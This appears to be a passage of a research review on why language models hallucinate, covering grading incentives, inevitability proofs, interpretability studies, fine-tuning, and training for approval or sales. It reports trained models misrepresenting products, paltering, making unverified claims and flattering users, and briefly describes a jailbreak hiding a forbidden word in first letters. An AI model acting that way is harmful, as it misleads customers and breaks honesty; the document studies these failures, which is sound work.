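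The calculation assumes that customers ask about jackets in the same proportions as the text mentions them. The model will make fewer errors if they mostly ask about bestsellers, and many more if they ask about this season's range. If the text contained 1,000 statements instead of 100 million, the term with N would grow to about 2.4 and the lower bound would drop below zero, so it would not rule out any error rate.

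### Why grading rewards guessing

These results describe models straight after pretraining. Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar jackets, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models discourages this. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a part number correctly, the guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is the better choice at any confidence above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine worked this way. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less for "I don't know" than for a decent answer containing a hallucination.

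OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

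The mathematics proves that guessing raises accuracy scores, but whether those scores lead developers to build models that guess depends on how companies work. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that teams use the scores to choose data, designs and algorithms. They do not measure this influence, but they show how a useful technique can look bad. They had four leading models answer each of 4,326 questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and correct answers in all four models, so a team that looked only at accuracy would reject the technique.

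Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The model is to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and an error scores −t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t and negative when p is smaller. With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, a misprint that the *Nature* version corrects.) A model that is 80% confident scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average and should answer. At 70%, it would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain.

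| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored −56 per hundred SimpleQA questions and o4-mini would have scored −201. A model that always abstained would have scored 0. However, neither model had been told about a penalty.

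A shop can derive its own threshold from its costs. Suppose that, compared with a transfer to staff, a correct answer saves it £10 and a wrong answer costs it £30. A wrong answer then loses three times as much as a correct answer saves, so t is 0.75. The threshold could be much lower for a question about a jacket's colour, and should be far higher for one about allergens in a fabric.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the rule to work by Chow in 1970. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal to tell the model the rule and to apply it to the main benchmarks, since few developers compete on separate hallucination tests.

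But a scoring rule can only reward a model for judging its own confidence well, not give it that ability, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that a badly calibrated model does not reliably abstain when its chance of being correct is below the threshold, however often it abstains. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four small open models. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, the threshold barely affected whether they abstained.

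The four leading models in the *Nature* study did better, abstaining more often as the threshold rose. According to Moon, though, all four scored worse at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than they would have by never answering. A deployer who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into an assistant's instructions should therefore test whether changing the number affects the assistant's behavior.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

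Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do, to argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. They treat a model as a program that returns an answer to every input. They assume that each input has exactly one correct answer and that the model learns from examples of inputs paired with their correct answers. They define a model as hallucinating if it gets at least one input wrong however many examples it has learned from.

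The proof uses diagonalisation. It lists all the models in some large family as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The correct answer to s₀ is then defined as anything other than h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ as anything other than h₁'s answer, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question is instead defined to differ from the answers of all the models up to that place in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The list can include every stage of every model's training, so more data does not help. A single model is also a list, so the argument applies to any individual model.

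The argument's weak point is that Xu and colleagues construct the correct answers to contradict the models. The theorem permits this because it allows any computable set of correct answers. A shop's returns policy is not constructed this way. It depends on a date and a type of item, and a few lines of ordinary code can apply it. Although the theorem shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, it leaves open whether a model can be right about this shop.

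Xu and colleagues also list realistic problems that are too hard for current models. One is the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a set of numbers add up to a given total. A customer who wants to spend a £50 voucher to the penny faces this problem. Assuming the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP, no model that works within the usual time limits can solve every case. For a basket of ten items, however, a simple program can try all the combinations.

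Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice. Infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, there are infinitely many possible customer messages longer than a million words, but a shop will probably never receive one. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be as small as one likes, even though infinitely many inputs still produce errors. They conclude that if a real model hallucinates often, the cause is its data or its algorithm. The proof does not show that any developer has enough data, and data on arbitrary facts about new products may not exist when the model is trained.

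A model can also avoid false statements by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but argue that any model that answers some unfamiliar questions will be wrong in some possible world. They also accept that their main theorem does not apply to a model that can look things up, because it then gets information about the correct answers from outside its training examples. They consider it an open question whether looking things up works on a large scale.

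*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) gives a different argument for inevitability. When new situations keep arising, no finite experience can guarantee correct answers, for people or machines. This is hard to dispute, but it makes hallucination inevitable only in the way that human error is, and it doesn't show how often hallucination occurs. The paper also accepts that reducing hallucinations under restricted conditions is worthwhile, and a shop's AI assistant works under such conditions.

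### Which results apply to an assistant that answers from documents

The argument about facts that appear only once applies when the model doesn't have the fact. If retrieval has placed the returns page in the model's input, it doesn't matter how often the policy appeared in the pretraining text. Kalai and Vempala say that there is "no clear statistical argument" for why closed-domain hallucinations must occur. Such hallucinations are avoidable in principle, because a system that can check replies against the source can discard those that fail. They may not be rare, though, since the check may itself rely on a model that makes mistakes.

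The more general bound, from classification, does cover prompts, including any retrieved page they contain. When the page is in the prompt, telling "30 days" from "60 days" is easy, so the misclassification rate can be close to zero, and the bound no longer implies any errors. The bound is also uninformative for many yes-or-no questions. If a customer asks whether she can return a jacket, the only wrong answer may be "yes", while "no" and "I don't know" are both valid. The ratio of valid to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is then 2, so the lower bound is negative whatever the model does.

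When retrieval finds nothing useful, the assistant is back in the situation the theorems describe. If a customer asks for a part number that no help page contains, it must guess from its training or abstain. A deployer still can't read an error rate off the bound, because customers use the post-trained model, whose δ may be large enough to cancel the whole bound. A large δ can be desirable if the model departs from calibration by abstaining more than its training text did, but it can also mean that the model is confidently wrong.

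The argument about grading still applies almost entirely, because it concerns any system that somebody scores. Kalai and colleagues note that retrieval does not remove the reward for guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer. A company's own targets can reward guessing in the same way that benchmarks do. If a shop judges its assistant by the share of conversations that end without a transfer to staff, a transfer scores zero, while a plausible made-up answer scores one unless the customer complains in time.

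The inevitability theorem is least relevant to such an assistant, because it can look things up and transfer customers, and its policies are far simpler than the truths the proof constructs.

These results do not cover some of the most common failures. The theorems assume that the source of facts is correct, so they do not apply to the outdated page behind the 45-day reply. They also define errors using only the prompt and the response. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Similarly, the customer didn't mention that her jacket was a sale item, and better calibration would not reveal that.

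## Experiments on how a model comes to answer what it does not know

The theorems explain why a model that lacks a fact may state a false one, but not what happens inside the model when it answers instead of declining. Researchers study this by changing one thing, such as a signal inside the model, a batch of training examples or a sentence in the question, and counting false answers before and after. If the count changes, they have found a cause of false answers in that model. The experiment doesn't measure how often that cause affects a company's customers, who ask different questions. Outsiders can't alter the insides of closed models such as Anthropic's Claude, so most of the evidence comes from smaller models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

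### Familiar names and the default to decline

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token. Some patterns in the activations stand for something recognisable, such as a sport or a famous person. Researchers call these patterns features, and can strengthen or weaken them while the model runs to see whether the reply changes.

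In a 2025 study in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not know. Haiku named pickleball when it was continuing a piece of text, but when it replied as an assistant, it apologised and said that it had no definitive record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The conversation format activates these features, so the model declines by default, and an unfamiliar name activates them more strongly. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer.

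To test this account, the researchers switched on the features for known names while asking about Batkin, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features while asking about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had activated several of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's name did. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku also declined to name a paper by Karpathy. If a shop's AI assistant works in the same way, it may be more likely to invent a zip's part number for a famous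 brand of jacket than for an obscure one, because the famous brand's name is familiar.

The study examined single prompts, so it gives no rates. Some interventions failed, including activating the features for unknown names, which did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

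### How much the familiarity signal explains

The Anthropic study built on *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025), which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (eight billion weights) and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. The researchers classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got none right. Some features responded almost only to known names, and others almost only to unknown ones. "12 Angry Men" activated a feature for known names, while the invented title "20 Angry Men" activated one for unknown names.

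Ferrando and colleagues then steered the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's pattern d to the activations x:

x_new = x + α × d

The number α sets how strongly a feature is turned up. When the feature for unknown names was turned up, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, but it also declined to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Turning up the feature for known names could make the model invent a birth date for a non-existent athlete, but reduced refusals only slightly over the whole set of questions. The experiment therefore shows much more clearly how to make this model decline than how to make it hallucinate. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

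*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in both directions on a newer model, Gemma 4 12B. Steering towards "unfamiliar" made the model decline every question about well-known names, and steering towards "familiar" made it stop declining questions about unknown and invented ones. Without steering, the model declined questions about seven of the well-known names, most of which had a weak familiarity signal.

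But steering can push a feature far beyond any value it reaches by itself, which may trigger processes that aren't involved in ordinary replies. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the feature for unknown names in Gemma 2 2B. They first repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown names, which raised the share of abstentions from 33% to 79%. On 400 new questions, setting the feature near the top of its natural range raised abstentions by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, while setting it beyond that range raised them by 12 points.

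The same team also compared matched questions about known and unknown names. Gemma abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the feature's value from an unknown-name question into its known-name partner reproduced about 12% of that gap, again no more than chance could explain. A similarly small change to a different signal linked to refusing instructions raised refusals by 29 percentage points, so the method can detect effects.

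The familiarity signal may instead be spread over many features. Che and Li also computed the average difference in all activations between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this broader signal reproduced 89% of the gap, but removing it closed only 7%, which could mean that other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, copying it reproduced 27% and removing it closed 61%. Familiarity seems to influence whether a model answers, but no single feature controls this, and the results differ between models.

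### Why a model answers despite signs that it should not

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the whole decision to answer or abstain in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Some of their questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and others needed several documents, one of which the researchers had removed. Much the same problem arises when a shop's assistant fails to retrieve the returns page.

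Before a model writes the first token of its reply, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest score among tokens that start an abstention from the highest score among all other tokens. They predicted that the model would answer if the difference was zero or more, and this prediction matched the actual reply in 97.6% of cases. The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models carried information about what they could not answer. It was still zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

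The researchers then identified the parts of each model that most influenced this decision, typically about 5% of all its parts. Parts that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and parts that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Moderately amplifying the abstaining parts cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32% to 41.5%. Even amplifying these parts a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers.

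Removing the parts of the models that favour answering made them answer more often, not less. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts also help the models tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A developer therefore can't stop a model from guessing by deleting the parts that seem to cause it.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Companies sometimes fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether teaching a model new facts makes it worse at using those it already knows. They trained PaLM 2-S, a Google model, only on questions that it had never answered correctly. After it had memorised all the answers, it correctly answered 55.8% of questions about the facts it had previously known best, compared with 95.6% when they stopped training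 at the point of best performance. The model learned unfamiliar facts slowly, so it had not learned most of them when training stopped early.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage in newer open models and looked for its cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Accuracy on other known facts first rose to 93%, as the model learned the question format, and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall when they left out the new facts, so fine-tuning by itself was not the cause.

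The damage might arise because the model runs out of room for facts, because it learns to always answer, or because new facts overwrite similar old ones. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which country each invented place is in. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. For two intermediate kinds of name, they replaced one or two parts of a realistic name with random characters. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts of each kind. Similarity measures how closely the model's activations for the invented names matched those for real cities before the training.

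| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic names, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic names, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Accuracy fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but by no more than 4 with a million random identifiers. If the model had been running out of capacity or learning to answer every question, accuracy should have fallen substantially in both cases.

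Kaplan and colleagues offer a simple model of what happens. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan:

change in score = learning rate × effect on the answer "Greece" × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

The learning rate is the size of each training step, and the overlap measures how similar the two names are inside the model. Over many new facts these small changes add up, and the model forgets the old fact when some wrong country scores higher than Italy. Facts whose correct answer leads by a wide margin take longer to forget. This account predicts which names cause more forgetting, but not exactly how much.

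A shop that fine-tunes a model on its catalogue may be close to the harmful case, since new product names often resemble old ones. But ordinary training data are less extreme than the data in these tests. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below its starting level.

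The mix of new and familiar facts in the training data also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions in which one kind of fact, such as the university, was always new. Its accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half for the people it had already learned about. When the training also included some familiar facts of the same kind, accuracy fell only gradually until new facts dominated. The affected models paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the words around it. Adding a small amount of familiar material near the end of training restored attention to the name and much of the lost accuracy. By analogy, a training set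 in which every price is new could do more harm than one that includes some prices the model has already learned.

These three studies measure whether a model forgets facts, not whether it becomes more likely to guess. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the latter with maths problems that lack necessary information. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for good answers, could cut the rate at which models declined such problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable reversed much of this decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. Training can therefore make a model forget facts and, separately, make it less likely to say when it cannot answer.

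### The wording of the question

A model can answer wrongly even when it has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) studied 13 models and found that more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors concerned facts that the model had stored but failed to recall. The strongest models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly, but only 11–12% when they reasoned first. Reasoning cannot recover facts that were never in the training text, which may include this season's part numbers.

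Whether a model answers correctly can depend on which name the customer uses. Che and Li asked Gemma 2 2B each question twice, once with a common name and once with a rare one. For example, they asked what genre a video game belongs to, calling it "Battlefield Play4Free" and then "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the question with the rare name recovered almost all of that gain, but copying only the feature for known names recovered none of it.

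Kim and colleagues took trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrong and tried other wordings, other instructions and other ways of sampling tokens, without adding any information. At least one variation produced the right answer for 62% of the errors. This would rarely help a customer, because Gemma answered the typical question in this group correctly in only 17% of 30 rewordings, and Llama in 13%.

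When they also added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", the share of errors that stayed wrong and confident under every variation fell from 36% to 4%. But an error left that group if even one variation made the model express doubt, so the model may still have guessed under the others.

### False premises and false documents

Customers often ask questions that contain a mistake, such as how to claim a loyalty discount that the shop has never offered. Such a question invites the assistant to explain how to claim it. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) connect accepting these mistakes to other ways models go along with what they are told. In each of six open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, they looked for neurons, the model's smallest computing units, whose activity predicted wrong answers to trivia questions. Fewer than one in a thousand neurons were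 enough to predict them.

They then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, such as the idea that cats have feathers, and to follow a false text about Marie Curie. They were also more likely to give up a correct answer when the user objected, and to obey harmful instructions. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, tripling the neurons' activity would raise these failures by only about five or six points. The trend was also uneven, and some models accepted fewer false premises at intermediate settings.

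A shop's assistant should usually follow the supplied text. If the returns page gives 30 days, the assistant should answer 30, even if the model learned 60 in training. But the same tendency leads it to repeat the outdated page behind the 45-day reply. Suppressing these neurons might make the model less likely to follow either page, and it cannot tell from the text alone which one is current. If the model receives both pages at once, a date on each would help it choose between them more than suppressing the neurons would.

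Later work casts doubt on how special the neurons are. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in two models with 4 billion weights, with stricter labelling of answers. They too could predict wrong answers from a small number of neurons. However, in Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 neurons they found closely tracked others that the search had not selected, so the selection was partly arbitrary.

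Switching the neurons off did not make the answers more accurate. In Gemma, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and in MedGemma, a medical version, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered Gemma's accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of its fall may have nothing to do with hallucination. These figures don't show whether the models hallucinated less, because Cavus and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that replaced some of its false answers with "I don't know" would have scored no better.

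### Requests that emerge over several messages

In a conversation, the assistant's earlier replies become part of its input. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return her jacket, the assistant says yes, and two messages later she mentions that it was a sale item. The assistant now has to contradict itself to give the correct answer.

In a related case from the Transformer Circuits Thread study, the researchers hid a forbidden word in the first letters of other words and asked Haiku for instructions based on it. Haiku spelled out the word and began to give the instructions, then started the next sentence with "However" and refused. Asking it to leave out punctuation made the trick somewhat more effective. Once Haiku had started the reply, the need to stay grammatical and consistent with the words already written kept it going. A mistaken "yes" might persist for similar reasons, although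 refusing a harmful request and correcting a mistake may work differently inside the model.

An assistant can also give in too easily, as the models tested by Gao and colleagues did when a user objected to a correct answer. Those tests involve short exchanges, so they don't measure how errors build up in long conversations. If an assistant adopted a wrong assumption after a hypothetical 5% of messages and never revised it, about 40% of ten-message conversations would contain at least one wrong assumption.

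## Experiments on training for approval or sales

Most of the false answers described so far came from models that lacked a fact or failed to recall it. A shop's AI assistant can also mislead customers when it has the right product record in its input, because its training rewarded replies that people like or that sell. In 2025, researchers trained small models this way in simulated shops and compared what the models told customers before and after the training.

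### Ratings given before the product arrives

A shopper who rates a chat as soon as it ends doesn't have the product yet, so she can only rate her expectations, which the chat has shaped. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a model for making customers too optimistic. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

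Suppose a customer wants a waterproof jacket. The record for a £60 jacket doesn't specify whether it is waterproof, and 30% of such jackets are. A £90 jacket certainly is. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Reply | Average rating straight after the chat | Average rating after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the £60 jacket is waterproof." | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| "I can't confirm that for the £60 jacket. The £90 one is waterproof." | 3.6 | 3.9 |

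Everyone who gets the first reply buys the £60 jacket. After the first rain, 30% of them rate the chat 5 and 70% rate it 1, for an average of 2.2. Of those who get the second reply, 60% buy the £90 jacket and rate the chat 4.5, and the rest buy nothing and rate it 3.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. If the training works perfectly, then

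new odds of the first reply = old odds × e^(difference in rating ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Say that the untrained model gives the first reply 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25, and that β is 0.5. With ratings from straight after the chat, the first reply leads by 1 point. Its odds rise to 0.25 × e² ≈ 1.85, so the model now gives it 65% of the time. With ratings from after delivery it trails by 1.7 points, and its share falls below 1%. The model has the same information about the jackets in both cases.

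### Feedback given in hindsight

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated marketplace. The assistant advised a customer on three products from one of ten categories, such as televisions. It was given each product's price and eight features, some of them listed as "not specified". The customer couldn't see the features and had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, talked to the assistants of two shops and picked the more satisfactory service. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons to train Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

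They also scored how well each customer did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the best possible score was 1.

When customers rated the service straight after the chat, Llama 2 7B's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' average score fell to −0.71. At least 71% of them must therefore have bought something unsuitable. *RLHS* simulates the outcome first, so that customers learn whether their purchase met their requirement before they rate the service. With this change, the average rating was only 0.41, but the customers' average score rose to 0.18.

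Hindsight about one purchase doesn't expose every misleading reply. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the model trained with hindsight said a $950 machine was the only match, although a $770 machine also had them. The customer found that the machine she bought had adjustable racks and never learned about the cheaper one, so she had no reason to give the reply a low rating.

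The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the help of two versions of Llama 3 8B. The participants chose from a few fixed questions and read answers that the models had written in advance.

| Result | Model trained on immediate feedback | Model trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
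| Customer's score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to a deployer. A shop that surveyed customers at the end of each chat would have found the two assistants equally good, although one led far more people to buy things they regretted.

### What the trained models told customers

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the same marketplace to examine the replies themselves. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. For 3,600 conversations, the team controlled what information the record contained about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, then counted how often Llama 3 8B told the customer that it did.

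| What the record lists | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training on immediate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Claims in the second row are closed-domain hallucinations, and claims in the third row contradict the record in the model's input. Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way.

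To find out whether training had confused the model about the facts, the researchers asked it separately, as a multiple-choice question, whether the product had the feature. They took the probability of its answer as its belief p, and coded its claim to the customer as y, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their "Bullshit Index" is

index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

An index near 0 means that the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs, because it either reports them or systematically states the opposite. An index near 1 means that claims and beliefs are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers conclude that the model had stopped reporting the truth more than it had lost track of it, though they acknowledge that a token's probability is an imperfect measure of belief.

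They also used another model, o3-mini, to label four kinds of misleading language, and estimated how much each kind changed the customer's score with the others held constant.

| Kind of language | Meaning | Increase after training | Effect on score before training | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Attractive wording without content | 39.8% | None clear | None clear |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers such as "may" or "some" | 26.8% | −0.15 | None clear |
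| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Paltering became more common and more harmful. In one conversation, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Two of the three machines available had one, and the record for the cheapest machine, at $268, didn't specify its filter. Before training, the model named the two suitable machines and said the cheaper one cost $302. After training, it recommended the $268 machine as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and described it as easy to empty and popular. Its factual statements agreed with the record, except for the remark about popularity.

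The increases were much smaller, at 8 to 10%, on a broader test of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant. The researchers also ran this test on commercial models without training them further. Instructions to serve both the user and a company with its own interests increased unverified claims by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning before answering, which helps models recall facts, increased GPT-4o-mini's empty rhetoric by 20.9% and its paltering by 11.5%.

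### Training to win sales

A company may care more about sales than ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B write one-paragraph pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. They told the models to encourage customers to buy while staying true to the product description. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who each chose between two pitches. In one training method, the model learned to imitate the pitch most customers chose. In the other, it also learned to predict the customers' comments on both pitches.

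The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different methods of training Llama. With the first method, the trained model's pitches beat the untrained model's in 56.3% of contests, and misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. With the second, the win rate was 55.9% and misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, about three more pitches in every thousand. These additional pitches may resemble one for a watch case that promised "soft and flexible silicone", a material the product description never mentioned.

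This rise may be noise. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times and flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's. Qwen's results don't fit a simple trade-off either. Under the first method, its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its pitches won barely more than half of the contests.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. This time, Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% under the second method, and every reading after training was higher than every reading before it. Misrepresentation increased in all eight combinations of model, method and set of customers, though often by less than the judge's readings varied. Training to win sales therefore probably increases false claims, but only slightly in this setting.

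The effect was far larger in the marketplace, probably because the customer there asked for one feature and a false "yes" was the easiest way to please her. A sales pitch can instead win through livelier wording. The researchers also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which accepted the job with sales pitches but rejected a similar one with election speeches.

### Agreeing with the customer

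Training for approval can also reward sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user regardless of the facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises several measurements of it. In one, by Wang and colleagues, models from seven families agreed with a user's wrong belief about the answer 63.7% of the time on average. In another, by Fanous and colleagues, models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. Those questions were about medicine and mathematics, not purchases.

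*Machine Bullshit* includes leading questions from buyers. In one example, GPT-4o-mini played a financial adviser selling a high-risk fund with opaque strategies. When the customer assumed that the risks weren't really a concern, the model acknowledged that investments carry risk but never plainly told her she was wrong, and it presented the lack of transparency as a source of flexibility.

Users' feedback can reinforce this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted sycophantic models more, even though talking to one about a personal conflict made them less willing to repair it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing a chatbot in public use, found that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and rarely after a clarifying question. A model trained directly on these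 ratings would learn to flatter people and to answer at length instead of asking what they meant. The developers used the ratings only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. In the jacket example, asking the customer whether she bought it in a sale would have prevented the misleading reply.

People may partly correct for flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gave AI advice to 1,500 participants across 30 decision settings. Although the advice was sycophantic, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Making it more sycophantic weakened this effect, but the study found no sign that market forces were pushing models to be more sycophantic. A customer can discount praise for her taste more easily than a false statement about a filter she can't inspect.

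### Assistants that carry advertising

A deployer can also make an assistant favour a product simply by writing this into its instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) recounts that chatbots carrying advertising are already in use. Google added advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to serve ads lowered its performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks, so ordinary quality tests might not reveal the practice.

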